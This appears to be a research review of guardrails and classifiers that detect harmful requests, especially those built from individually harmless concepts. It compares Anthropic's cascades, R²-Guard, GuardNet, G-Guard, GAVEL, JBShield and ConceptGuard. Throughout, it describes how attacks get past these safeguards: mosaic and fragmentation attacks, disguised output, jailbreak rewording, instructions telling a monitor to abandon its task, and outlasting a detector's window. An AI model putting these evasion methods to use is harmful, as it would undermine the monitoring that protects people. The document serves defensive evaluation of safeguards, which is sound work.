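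| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in computing cost. The final system's lower vulnerability rate could easily be luck, because at the cascade's rate 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 findings on average, and one or none nearly half the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs combined, which had eight findings in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000. If the systems were equally vulnerable, a split at least this favourable to the newer designs would occur only about 4% of the time. But Anthropic had also changed the underlying models, replaced four of the eight questions and restructured the rewards. The pooled result is evidence that the safeguards improved, but it cannot show how much of the improvement came from reading prompt and response together.

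Anthropic measured the 0.05% flag rate by running the final system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, without blocking anything. It compares this with the 0.38% in the original paper, an 87% reduction. The reduction is only about a third when compared with Anthropic's own reimplementation of the separate classifiers, which refused 0.073% of traffic. The exchange classifier and the first cascade both refused less than the final system.

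A rate of 0.05% means one flag per 2,000 queries. If one query in 100,000 were a real attack and the system caught it, about one flag in 50 would be correct. Errors may also be more common in sensitive fields. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, but they give no figures and report no test with benign twins.

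### What disguise costs the attacker

An attack that gets past every safeguard is less useful if it makes the model worse at the task. Cunningham and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly. Under two attacks that each split the request into fragments and disguised the output, its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49%.

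The questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. The first attack therefore removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half. The loss could be even more serious than these figures suggest for someone without expert knowledge, because they cannot tell which answers are wrong and a dangerous project usually requires many correct steps in a row.

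Both attacks combined fragmentation with disguised output, so the figures do not show how much fragmentation alone reduces performance. The reduction may be small for capable models, judging by how reliably three models reconstructed divided harmless goals in the long-context study by Fu and colleagues. Much of the loss on GPQA may therefore have come from the disguised output, though the models and tasks were too different for a firm conclusion. The gap between 32.3% and 49% also shows that some disguises preserve far more ability than others, which gives attackers good reason to look for better ones.

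A combined-concept prompt in plain language would presumably not reduce the model's ability in this way, because the model reads an ordinary question and writes an ordinary answer. If so, the loss of ability that partly protects against reconstruction attacks would not protect against these prompts.

### The classifiers in use in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report released with the models in September 2026, described a cascade for cybersecurity modelled on this research. A probe screens all traffic to Fable 5.1, the version for general use, and escalates whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity. The probe's verdict and that of a trained language model then together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. When it blocks a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces.

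This first stage differs from the one in the research paper, which looked for attempted jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues contrasted their approach with OpenAI's, whose first stage was a fast classifier for topics such as biology. Screening by topic is better suited to combined concepts because the first stage only has to recognise the field, not the harm. It would still miss a combination if the separate concepts all seemed to belong to some other field.

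These newer safeguards block far more on purpose, so the 0.05% flag rate does not apply to them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and that it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

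The margin was even wider in biology, where Fable 5 launched with almost all queries blocked. Blocking a whole field removes the need to distinguish harmful combinations from similar harmless ones, but it also blocks students, patients and doctors who ask about that field. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reported that a rewritten constitution, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, had reduced the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional researchers gained much less than people with everyday health questions.

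External tests of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards found no attack that worked across tasks. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on one of these tests, sent over 6,500 requests, and reported 11 possible breaks. One turned out to be permitted work. In the other ten, the testers used a mosaic attack, splitting the task into requests that were each defensive or educational and allowed by Anthropic's policy. Six of the ten produced no working exploit, and the other four produced one only when a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the overall objective.

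## Guardrails that model links between harm categories and between entities

Anthropic's classifiers learn harmful combinations from examples, so nobody can look up which combinations they cover. Other researchers have built links between concepts into their detectors. Some detectors link categories of harm, such as weapon use and violence, while others turn the prompt into a graph of connected words or entities.

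### From separate scores to one probability

Kang and Li proposed R²-Guard in July 2024, when guard models typically learned each category of harm separately. R²-Guard uses all the category scores rather than only the highest. It feeds them into a probabilistic graphical model, which describes how uncertain facts depend on one another.

People write the dependencies as rules. A direct rule links a category to the verdict, as in "self-harm implies unsafe". An indirect rule links two categories, as in "weapon use implies violence" or "stating an intent to self-harm implies not giving instructions for it". The conference version of the paper, Kang and Li (2025), uses 35 direct rules and 17 indirect ones.

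In its main form, a Markov logic network, the model considers every "possible world", meaning every way of marking the categories and the verdict "unsafe" as true or false. A world gets more weight if it agrees with the classifiers and obeys the rules:

F(μ | x) = ∏ᵢ [pᵢμᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − μᵢ)] × exp(∑ⱼ wⱼ · I[μ ~ Rⱼ])

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the prompt or response under review.
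- μ is one possible world, a list of n zeros and ones. The first n − 1 entries stand for the categories and the last, μₙ, for "unsafe".
- pᵢ is the probability, according to the learned classifiers, that entry i is true of x. The classifiers also supply pₙ, a first estimate that x is unsafe.
- Rⱼ is a rule and wⱼ its weight.
- I[μ ~ Rⱼ] equals 1 if the world obeys the rule and 0 if it breaks it.

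The combined probability is the share of the total weight that belongs to worlds marked unsafe:

P(unsafe | x) = (sum of F over worlds with μₙ = 1) / (sum of F over all worlds)

### Two scores below the threshold

Suppose the categories are weapon use and violence, the flagging threshold is 0.5, and the classifiers' first estimate is 0.40 throughout. Each category has a direct rule with a weight of 1. A world breaks this rule only if the category is true and "unsafe" is false, and breaking it divides the world's weight by e (about 2.72). The numbers in the table are illustrative but follow from the paper's formula.

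| Weapon score | Violence score | P(unsafe), direct rules only | P(unsafe), with "weapon use implies violence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.416 | 0.411 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.490 | 0.450 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.490 | 0.488 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.566 | 0.553 |

Raising one score leaves the result below 0.5, and raising both takes it over. With direct rules only, the sums simplify to

odds of unsafe = 0.40/0.60 × 1/(1 − 0.632·p(weapon)) × 1/(1 − 0.632·p(violence))

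where 0.632 is 1 − 1/e. For the last row, this gives 0.667 / (0.716 × 0.716) = 1.30, or a probability of 1.30/2.30 = 0.57.

Each category multiplies the odds by its own factor, regardless of the other category's score. The log-odds are therefore an additive score, so direct rules alone would fail on the earlier table of four concepts.

Indirect rules do create an interaction. In the last column it is 0.553 − 0.450 − 0.488 + 0.411 = 0.026, compared with almost zero for the direct rules. The added rule makes a world with weapon use but no violence less likely, so a high weapon score raises the result less when the violence score is not also high. "Implies not" rules have the opposite effect. If weapon use implied no violence, the result for two raised scores would fall from 0.566 to 0.540.

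The formula leaves the first estimate unchanged when a combination raises no category score. If both scores were 0, for example, it would return the first estimate of 0.40. This could happen with a request to get a child to bet if neither concept belonged to any harm category.

Someone could add detectors for "child" and "betting" and a rule that the two together imply unsafe. With a weight of 1, that rule would raise the probability of unsafe from 0.40 to 0.64 when both concepts were certainly present and leave it at 0.40 when only one was. Two such rules would get the whole four-concept table right. But Kang and Li represent their rules as arrows from one category to another, and no arrow starts from a pair.

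### What the tests of R²-Guard showed

The 2024 version compared R²-Guard with eight other guards on six benchmarks, and the conference version added three more guards. The guards are scored by AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against catch rate as the threshold varies, where 1 is perfect. In the 2024 version, R²-Guard averaged 0.869 and the best of the other eight averaged 0.816. The table shows selected results from the conference version.

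| Benchmark | Llama Guard | Aegis-Permissive | Highest category score | R²-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Mod | 0.788 | 0.850 | 0.863 | 0.928 |
| ToxicChat | 0.698 | 0.762 | 0.887 | 0.905 |
| XSTest | 0.765 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.917 |
| Overkill | 0.855 | 0.912 | 0.915 | 0.933 |
| BeaverTails | 0.789 | 0.806 | 0.795 | 0.830 |
| TwinSafety | 0.737 | 0.773 | 0.642 | 0.781 |
| Average | 0.772 | 0.831 | 0.833 | 0.882 |

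The fairest comparison is with the "highest category score" column, because that method uses the same classifiers as R²-Guard and only combines their scores differently. R²-Guard's gain is largest on TwinSafety, the set of near-identical safe and unsafe texts, where AUPRC rises from 0.642 to 0.781. But Aegis-Permissive, a single guard, scored 0.773 on the same set. R²-Guard's classifiers include Aegis models, so its rules may mostly have recovered information on this set that taking the maximum score discards.

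Most of the improvement came from the indirect rules. Direct rules alone raised the average from 0.833 to 0.841, and adding the indirect rules raised it to 0.882. This fits the arithmetic above, in which only the indirect rules create an interaction. But the links are between categories of harm, and none of the six benchmarks isolates combinations of harmless concepts.

Kang and Li also ran four jailbreak algorithms on harmful requests from AdvBench and counted how many each guard flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

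| Attack | Llama Guard | Highest category score | R²-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 88% | 100% |
| GCG (five variants) | 36–71% | 66–81% | 97–100% |
| AutoDAN | 74% | 80% | 95% |
| PAIR | 49% | 56% | 58% |
| TAP | 10% | 28% | 38% |

R²-Guard withstood GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to a request, much better than PAIR and TAP, which have a language model reword it. The headline average of 98.7% excludes PAIR and TAP; including them lowers it to 86.0%. Kang and Li point out that rewording can make a request less harmful, for example by turning a gun into a water gun, so some of the misses may not be errors. But of these attacks, rewording is the most similar to a combined-concept prompt in plain language, and the rules added only about two percentage points against PAIR.

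AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so these catch rates have no matching false positive rates. This matters more than usual for R²-Guard because, as long as the direct rules have positive weights, its combined probability can never be lower than the classifiers' first estimate, since a world marked unsafe obeys every direct rule. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, some of the extra catches could therefore come from higher scores for harmful and harmless texts alike. The AUPRC results don't have this problem, because they depend only on how well a guard ranks harmful texts above harmless ones.

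The rule weights can be trained on simulated category scores or on real labelled texts. The first version of the paper concluded that simulated data worked as well as real data on ToxicChat and BeaverTails. The conference version compares both against a baseline with weights fixed at 1 and concludes that both kinds of training helped, but real data helped more.

The computation needed to consider every possible world grows quickly as categories are added. With 20 categories and the verdict, there are 2²¹ worlds, or about 2.1 million. A second form of the model, a probabilistic circuit, groups related categories and applies the rules within each group. Four groups of five, each with the verdict included, need 4 × 2⁶ = 256 worlds. In the first version's tests, this cut the time for the logical step from 0.112 to 0.006 seconds without lowering average AUPRC. However, the grouping deliberately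 separates categories with little logical connection, such as self-harm and sexual content, and detecting an unusual combination might require a link between them.

No independent re-test of R²-Guard seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, so the evidence for its advantage comes from its developers' own experiments. The guards it outperformed are also old now.

### Who does what to whom

A list of topics leaves out the relations between them. Two questions about a nephew and a bet can contain the same topics and have very different purposes:

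| Prompt | Topics | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| "How can I get my nephew, who is 12, to place a bet for me?" | child, betting | user persuades child; child places bet |
| "How can I stop my nephew, who is 12, from placing bets?" | child, betting | user stops child; child places bet |

A graph can store each relation as an arrow from one entity to another, with a label such as "persuades" or "stops". A detector could then treat the two prompts differently even though their topic lists match. Without the labels, both prompts would produce the same graph, with one arrow from the user to the child and another from the child to the bet.

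*GuardNet* (Forough, Maheri and Haddadi, 2025) connects the tokens of a prompt, which are words or parts of words. An existing language model, Longformer, first gives each token a list of numbers that reflects its context. GuardNet then links two tokens if they are adjacent, if Longformer's attention mechanism gives the pair a high weight, or if they have a direct grammatical connection, such as a verb and its subject. A graph neural network, which repeatedly updates each token's numbers using the tokens linked to it, classifies the whole prompt. If it flags the prompt, a second network finds the suspicious tokens and masks them before the prompt goes to the protected model.

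GuardNet stores grammatical links without labels. In both "the child paid the uncle" and "the uncle paid the child", the two nouns connect to the same verb, and the graph doesn't record which one is the subject. The numbers from Longformer can still preserve this distinction because they depend on word order.

GuardNet had an F1 score of 99.8% on prompts from an automated jailbreak generator, compared with 66.4% for an earlier method, TextDefense. It scored 94.8% and 98.9% on two sets of attacks that try to extract a system's hidden instructions, and above 95% when trained on one of these sets and tested on the other. It took an average of about 40 to 50 milliseconds to process these shorter prompts and 0.79 seconds to process the long ones from the jailbreak generator.

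The scores show that GuardNet detects the output of particular attack tools, which is much easier than detecting a harmful relation in plain language. The harmless inputs in the instruction-extraction sets came from financial news and film reviews, so GuardNet could have told them apart from the attacks by style alone. Even so, the reported accuracy and precision on the financial set imply that it flagged roughly one harmless input in nine. Forough and colleagues credit the graph for the improvement over TextDefense, but they did not test a version without it, so Longformer's own representation might account for much of the performance.

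G-Guard stores relations more explicitly. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An attention-aware GNN-based input defender against multiturn jailbreak on LLMs*, designed it for attacks that unfold over a conversation. It works in five steps:

1. An extraction tool finds the entities in the user's message and the relations between them, with a short description of each.
2. A language model turns the descriptions into lists of numbers.
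3. G-Guard adds a node for the message itself, connects it to the entities it mentions, and merges this graph with those from earlier messages.
4. It looks up the most similar question in a database of labelled examples and adds that question to the graph, marked as harmful or benign.
5. A graph neural network classifies the latest message.

For a single prompt, the merging step would be unnecessary and the rest could stay the same. It is less clear how much the relations would contribute. The paper describes how to turn them into numbers but not how the classifier uses those numbers, and the standard network it cites takes only one weight per connection.

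The table gives the accuracy of G-Guard with and without the lookup in step 4.

| Test set | Llama Guard 3 | G-Guard without lookup | G-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| JailbreakBench | 50% | 53% | 76% |
| Conversations written by ChatGPT | 35% | 80% | 96% |

The perfect score on HarmBench has little value because a system that flagged every message would also score 100%. Llama Guard flagged nothing there and had an accuracy of 0%, so the set can't have contained any benign messages. On JailbreakBench, which does contain benign messages, the graph alone did hardly better than Llama Guard, which again flagged nothing.

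Nearly all of the improvement on JailbreakBench came from the lookup. Huang and colleagues used HarmBench, JailbreakBench and GPT-4o as sources for both the harmful questions in the database and the tests. If the database still contained the question that a test conversation was built from, the lookup could supply the answer. The results are therefore weak evidence that representing relations improves detection.

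### Missing rules, faulty graphs and new combinations

A written rule helps only with a combination that someone has thought of. If each of R²-Guard's 35 direct rules concerns a different category, those categories form 595 pairs, and its 17 indirect rules cover at most 3% of them. There are far more concepts than categories of harm. Writing rules for relations would multiply the work again, since "persuades", "pays" and "dares" may each need a rule, or a detector that groups them reliably. However, developers can inspect rules and add a new one without retraining the whole guard, as Kang and Li did when they added hate, sexual content, harassment and violence one after another.

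Graph extraction introduces its own errors. If the meaning of a prompt depends on three relations and the extractor gets each right 90% of the time, independently, it gets all three right only 0.9³ = 73% of the time. One error can reverse the verdict. If the extractor reads "stop my nephew from placing bets" as "my nephew places bets", the harmless question looks like the harmful one. Pronouns, irony and unstated facts are harder to extract. In the rhyme about the classmate and the pig, the extractor would have to recognize that the two are the same character.

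A graph network trained on labelled prompts doesn't need a written rule for each combination, but it does need examples it can generalise from. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that G-Guard's effectiveness against unseen types of attack is uncertain.

### Guards that reason about the whole prompt

A language model can also work out the relations in ordinary text before it labels the prompt. *GuardReasoner* (Liu et al., 2025) trained guards to do this and reported an average F1 score 21 points above Llama Guard 3's on 13 benchmarks. *RSafe* (Zheng et al.) also lets the user state the safety policy that the guard should reason about. Neither approach needs a fixed list of links.

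*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes ARBITER, a guard that is particularly well suited to benign twins. It independently writes the most plausible harmless and most plausible harmful interpretations of a prompt, then compares them. A harmless reading of the first question about the nephew is hard to defend because the user wants the child to bet, while a harmful reading of the second question is implausible.

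Reasoning in text is slow. ARBITER took nearly ten seconds per prompt when it processed prompts one at a time. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* presents its successor, LR-GUARD, which replaces the written reasoning with 32 special tokens: eight for the harmless interpretation, eight for the harmful one and 16 for the comparison. LR-GUARD processes all 32 at once and took about half a second per prompt.

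In the table, each guard trained and was tested on the same dataset. The figures are F1 scores.

| Guard | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best listed guard without reasoning | 87.5 | 88.9 | 82.2 |
| ARBITER | 87.2 | 89.1 | 82.3 |
| LR-GUARD | 88.0 | 88.9 | 83.7 |

Reasoning made almost no difference on familiar data but seems to help more on unfamiliar data. Among the models trained on AEGIS2.0 and tested on WildGuardMix, ARBITER scored 84.2 and LR-GUARD 82.9, against 82.1 for the best guard without reasoning. On XSTest, which includes harmless prompts with alarming words, LR-GUARD had a false positive rate of 4.0%. But the same version flagged 40% of the harmless prompts in AEGIS2.0, perhaps because the datasets use different boundaries between safe and unsafe. None of these tests measures performance on combined-concept prompts separately, so they cannot show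 whether reasoning about the whole prompt detects such prompts better than written rules do.

Irrelevant text can also change a guard's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025) tested guards with added documents like those a chatbot retrieves to answer a question. Depending on the guard, 3 to 24% of verdicts on user prompts changed, and on average 72% of the changes made a correct verdict wrong. Guards based on OpenAI's GPT-oss reasoning models changed their verdicts on prompts less often than the Llama Guard family. But GPT-oss-20B, the second most stable guard for prompts, was the least stable for responses.

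Explanations from a reasoning guard are also less dependable than R²-Guard's rules, which directly determine its combined probability. LR-GUARD can reconstruct its reasoning in text after it has decided. A human annotator checked 100 examples and found that the reconstructed reasoning reached the same verdict as the guard in 85.

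## Rules over concepts detected inside the model

Written rules can also use a model's activations instead of text classifier scores, and the concepts in a rule then don't have to be categories of harm. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, released in January 2026, whose rules combine "cognitive elements". An element is one recognisable thing a model is doing or discussing, such as threatening someone, telling the user to click on something, or discussing taxes.

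The paper uses 23 elements, most of them harmless alone, and nine rules that specify which combinations count as misuse. In conference slides with the same title, Pankajakshan, Zloczower and colleagues (2026) argue that harmful behaviour emerges from combinations of smaller patterns, which are too subtle for broad labels such as "harmful" to capture.

### How GAVEL works

1. For each element, a language model writes about 300 short texts that evoke it. The texts for "threaten", for example, are threatening sentences.
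2. The protected model revises each text under an instruction to think about the element. The system stores the activations behind every token that the model writes.
3. A small neural network learns to recognise the elements from these activations. It gives each element a separate probability, so several can be high on the same token.
4. In use, the network reads the model's activations in segments of five tokens. When an element's probability passes a threshold, the element goes on a record.
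5. The system checks the record against the rules. If one matches, the system can stop the response, replace it or alter the activations to steer the model away.

The record has one entry per element, which is 1 if the element appeared on any of the last N tokens and 0 otherwise. A rule joins these entries with AND, OR and NOT. In most experiments, N covered the whole conversation, so an element that appeared once stayed on the record until the end.

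Rules of this form can sort the four pairs of concepts that defeat every additive score. For adjustable sensitivity, GAVEL can also replace the yes-or-no AND with a geometric mean of the k elements' probabilities:

S = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)^(1/k)

With probabilities of 0.90 and 0.04, the score is √0.036, or about 0.19, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.47. One missing element therefore keeps the score low even if the other is almost certainly present.

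The network takes as input the model's attention outputs, which are produced when each token takes in information from earlier ones. Rozenfeld and colleagues compared these with the outputs of the model's MLP layers, which process each token position separately. The average true positive rate was 95.5% with attention outputs and 82.3% with MLP outputs. More than half of that gap comes from one category, racism, where the rate was 100% with attention outputs and 31% with MLP outputs. Without that category, the averages are 95.0% and 88.8%.

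Each training text evokes only one element, so the network might not have recognised several at once. The paper reports that 54% of the detected malicious dialogues had several elements active on the same token, and its appendix gives the same figure for all the conversations in the evaluation. Nobody checked by hand whether the network had labelled those tokens correctly.

### The phishing rule on a harmful request and its twin

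Phishing messages trick people into giving away information or clicking on malicious links. The paper's readable rule against writing them is

creating content AND (directive to click OR directive to grant access OR directive to give personal information)

Suppose one user asks for a message that appears to come from a bank and gets customers to hand over their passwords, and another, who runs staff training, asks for a handout on recognising such messages. The table shows how the rule applies to both requests, assuming the network detects each element exactly as defined.

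| What the model has written | Elements on the record | Does the rule match? |
|---|---|---|
| The fake message's greeting | creating content | No |
| A line telling customers to click on a link | creating content, directive to click | Yes |
| The handout's introduction | creating content | No |
| A warning never to click on unexpected links | creating content | No |
| A line telling staff to click "Report" | creating content, directive to click | Yes |

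The handout passes, but it would match the rule if it gave staff a legitimate instruction or included a sample phishing message. An invitation to a club dinner with a booking link would also match. The rule has no element for deception, and deception is what makes the first request harmful.

The formula the paper lists for this rule differs again. It replaces the directive to grant access with a broader directive to provide something, and it only requires personal information to be present as a topic, rather than a directive to give it. A handout that only explained why staff should protect their personal information could match this formula.

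### Detection and false alarms

For each of nine kinds of misuse, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects. The researchers set aside 50 of the harmful ones to calibrate thresholds. The conversations are 7 to 18 exchanges long, so the results are about harm that develops over a dialogue and apply only indirectly to single prompts.

GAVEL's results differ somewhat between the paper's tables, so the table below gives ranges. The last column shows results for an "activation classifier", which was trained to recognize the nine kinds of misuse directly from 9,000 harmful conversations. All figures are for Mistral-7B, a small open model.

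| Misuse | Harmful conversations GAVEL detected | Harmless conversations GAVEL flagged | Harmless conversations the activation classifier flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 95–97% | 0% | 35% |
| SQL injection (attacks on databases) | 89–94% | 0% | 3% |
| Reinforcing delusions | 90–92% | 0–1% | 7% |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | 99–100% | 0% | 3% |
| Election propaganda | 99% | 1–2% | 12% |
| Racism | 99–100% | 0–9% | 2% |
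| Tax scams | 86–94% | 0–2% | 1% |
| Romance scams | 96–100% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Online shopping scams | 89–90% | 0–14% | 0% |

In the main comparison, GAVEL's AUC averaged 0.99 and the activation classifier's averaged 0.97. Llama Guard 4 and RepBending, a method that retrains the model, both averaged 0.87, and OpenAI's moderation service averaged 0.69. The moderation service had an AUC of 0.50 on all three kinds of scam, the same as guessing, but this is weak evidence of its quality because it looks for a fixed list of harms. The activation classifier is a more informative comparison because it reads the same kind of activations as GAVEL. However, it was trained only on harmful conversations, and a version also trained on harmless near-misses might have raised far fewer false alarms.

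With zero false alarms in 500 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. GAVEL also did worse on everyday text than on these test sets, flagging 8.8% of conversations from UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot dialogues, and 0.8% from a collection of everyday conversations. The activation classifier flagged 3% and 0%. A rate of 8.8% is far too high for a system that stops responses, and broad rules such as the phishing rule could partly explain it.

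A test with GPT-4 as the monitor also suggests that some rules are too broad. GPT-4 flagged 30% of the harmless conversations about elections when it received the definitions behind the rules, and none when it didn't. The election rule is "creating content AND electoral politics", which a neutral guide for voters satisfies. GAVEL flagged only 1 to 2% of the same conversations, so its network seems to have learned something narrower than the rule's wording.

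### Tests with disguised harm

GPT-4, when given the definitions, detected as many of the original harmful conversations as GAVEL did. Rozenfeld and colleagues then altered the conversations in three ways. The figures are averages over the nine categories.

| Version of the harmful conversations | Detected by GAVEL | Detected by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 94% |
| Mixed with a lot of harmless text | 94% | 23% |
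| With instructions to the monitor to abandon its task | 94% | 56% |
| Reworded to avoid detection | 95% | 84% |

GAVEL suits the middle two tests because it does not follow instructions in the text, and because harmless padding cannot remove an element from a record that covers the whole conversation. However, padding could add elements, and the paper gives no false positive rates for these tests.

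Rewording is the most relevant test for harm expressed in plain language. GAVEL held up well on average, but its detection of tax scams fell from 86% to 71%, while GPT-4 still caught 91%. The tax rule requires both a threat and a mention of taxes, and a politer scam may lack the threat. That would fit Karne's finding that softer wording weakens a model's internal signal of harm. None of the tests included an attacker who deliberately avoided the elements in a rule. Rozenfeld and colleagues expect this to be difficult, because a scam that drops its threats may stop working, but they leave it to future research.

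GAVEL was also tested on chatbots that covertly promote a medical service while pretending to give neutral advice. This case resembles compositional harm more closely than most of the nine categories do, since healthcare, promotion and building trust are each harmless alone. GAVEL detected 73% of these conversations and flagged 1% of the harmless ones, while GPT-4 detected 24% and flagged no harmless ones. An honest advertisement for a clinic could still satisfy GAVEL's rule, because the rule can be met by open promotion instead of deception.

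### JBShield's two concepts

An earlier design, *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), uses a rule that joins only two concepts with a single AND. It is based on the idea that a jailbreak prompt still contains harmful meaning that the model recognises (the "toxic" concept), plus something that pushes the model to comply (the "jailbreak" concept).

Each concept is a direction in the model's activations at the last token of a prompt. To find the toxic direction, the researchers pair 30 harmful prompts with 30 harmless ones at random, subtract the activations within each pair and extract the main direction of the differences. The jailbreak direction comes from jailbreak prompts and plain harmful prompts in the same way. For a new prompt with activations h, the score for a concept is

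s = cos(h − m, v)

where v is the concept's direction and m is an average over reference prompts, harmless ones for the toxic concept and plain harmful ones for the jailbreak concept. The cosine is close to 1 if the prompt differs from the reference in the same direction as the calibration examples did. JBShield flags the prompt only if both scores reach their thresholds.

Across five open models and nine types of jailbreak, JBShield averaged an accuracy of 0.95 and an F1 score of 0.94, while Llama Guard averaged 0.62 and 0.75. The reported "accuracy" seems to be the share of jailbreaks caught, because some methods score 0.00 on tests in which half of the prompts were harmless. If so, JBShield's averages imply that it flagged roughly 7% of harmless prompts.

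Those results came from calibrating JBShield separately on 30 examples of each attack. When the researchers calibrated it on one attack and tested it on another, most F1 scores stayed above 0.86. On Puzzler, an attack that hints at a request without stating it, the score fell below 0.2.

The paper includes something close to a benign twin test. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues took 850 jailbreak prompts and replaced the harmful request in each with a harmless one. The jailbreak concept should then be present and the toxic concept absent, so JBShield should let the prompts through. It wrongly detected the toxic concept in 3 to 9% of them on three of the models, but in 81% on Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B. The paper describes this as a slight decline. Requiring both concepts prevents few false alarms if the detector for one responds to almost every prompt that contains the other.

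JBShield is also unsuited to combined-concept prompts written in plain language. They contain no jailbreak concept, so its rule would not match even if the model detected the harm. The design leaves plain harmful requests to the model's own refusal training. In the GAVEL experiments, which tested JBShield on misuse in long dialogues, it caught 28% of harmful conversations and flagged only 1% of harmless ones.

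### ConceptGuard and sparse autoencoders

GAVEL's designers choose the concepts first and then teach a network to find them. A sparse autoencoder works in the opposite order, by extracting candidate concepts from activations without any labels. It is a small network that converts a list of activations x into a longer list of "features" f, and then tries to reconstruct x from f. Training minimises

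(reconstruction error) + λ × (sum of the sizes of the features)

The penalty λ makes most features zero for any given token. Because only a few can be active at a time, each tends to specialise in a recurring pattern. A person or another model then has to identify that pattern from the texts that activate the feature.

Aswal and Hudelot (2025) built blocking rules on such features in *LLMSymGuard*, also known as ConceptGuard. They trained a sparse autoencoder on first-layer activations from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, using 1,500 harmful prompts. Only 473 of the autoencoder's 8,192 features were active enough to use. Of these, 339 responded to punctuation, common words or stock phrases, and 134 to meaningful content, such as crime and evading the police.

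These 134 features are far less specific than GAVEL's elements. Each responded strongly to several categories of harm, and 131 responded to "Illegal and Dangerous Activities". The researchers' general formula allows rules that name particular combinations of features, but the rules they tested mostly count how many features fire. They used 250 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones.

| Condition for blocking | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
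|---|---|---|
| Any feature fires | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| At least 8 firings in the prompt | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| At least 10 firings in the prompt | 70.0% | 23.6% |
| At least 8 features fire on one token | 78.8% | 21.6% |
| All 134 features fire | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B), for comparison | 39.2% | 0% |

The paper presents the conditions with 8 and 10 firings as different rules, but their formulas are the same. Aswal and Hudelot also tuned each rule's settings for the best results and describe no separate tuning data, so the figures are probably optimistic. Even the best rule blocks more than a fifth of harmless prompts.

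Counting features has the same limit as other additive scores, because a count is an additive score with equal weights. The first layer is also an unpromising place to look for combinations, because the model has done little by then to relate the words to one another. GAVEL worked best with layers 13 to 26 of Mistral-7B. Aswal and Hudelot call their work a proof of concept and plan to study other layers, so their weak results don't mean that rules on autoencoder features fail in general.

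### Why appearing together is not enough

A rule over a record shows that certain elements appeared in the same window, but not that they are related. For example, a conversation might begin with a poem for a birthday card and end an hour later with help installing a printer, including an instruction to click "Next". The record would then contain both halves of the phishing rule.

Long windows also collect errors. Suppose that the network wrongly detects a given element on one reading in 10,000. Over 2,000 readings, the chance of at least one such error is

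1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.18

If errors are independent, a rule with two elements would match by accident in about 3.3% of conversations of that length. With a window of 200 readings, the chance at any given moment would be about 0.04%. But a short window would let a scammer evade the rule by chatting harmlessly between the steps of a scam until the earlier elements fell outside the window.

A stricter rule could require the elements to appear on the same token. If 54% of the detected malicious dialogues had several elements active on one token, this rule would miss the other 46%. Even when the elements did share a token, the rule would not establish a relation between them. In "the bank will never tell you to click on a link", the subject and the action are next to each other, but the sentence is a warning.

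Online shopping is a good test of this problem because honest and dishonest sellers do much the same things. GAVEL's rule for shopping scams requires personal information, a means of payment and an instruction such as "buy" or "send". A genuine shop's assistant could easily produce all three when taking an order. This category had the highest false positive rate in any of the paper's tables, 14%, although its rate is zero in the main results.

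GAVEL can include a relation by making it part of an element. "Directive to click" already does this to some extent, because it means that the model is generating an instruction to click, not just text about clicking. In the example of the child and the bet, an element called "urging a child to gamble" would exclude the parent who asks about gambling advertisements. However, that element detects only one specific harm and can't be reused in other rules as "child" and "gambling" could. Rozenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that very narrow elements make the rules unwieldy, while broad ones bring back the false alarms.

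### What the rules cost and what they offer

A rule can only use elements that somebody has defined. GAVEL's 23 elements include neither "child" nor "gambling", so writing a rule for that pair would require extending the list. Someone also has to think of each harmful combination, as with R²-Guard's rules.

To reduce this work, Rozenfeld and colleagues released a tool in which language models propose elements, rules and training texts from a description of the misuse. Its rules detected 91 to 98% of examples in three external tests on hate speech and political risk, but only 76% in one on phishing. The paper doesn't report false positive rates for these tests, which would matter most for rules that no person wrote.

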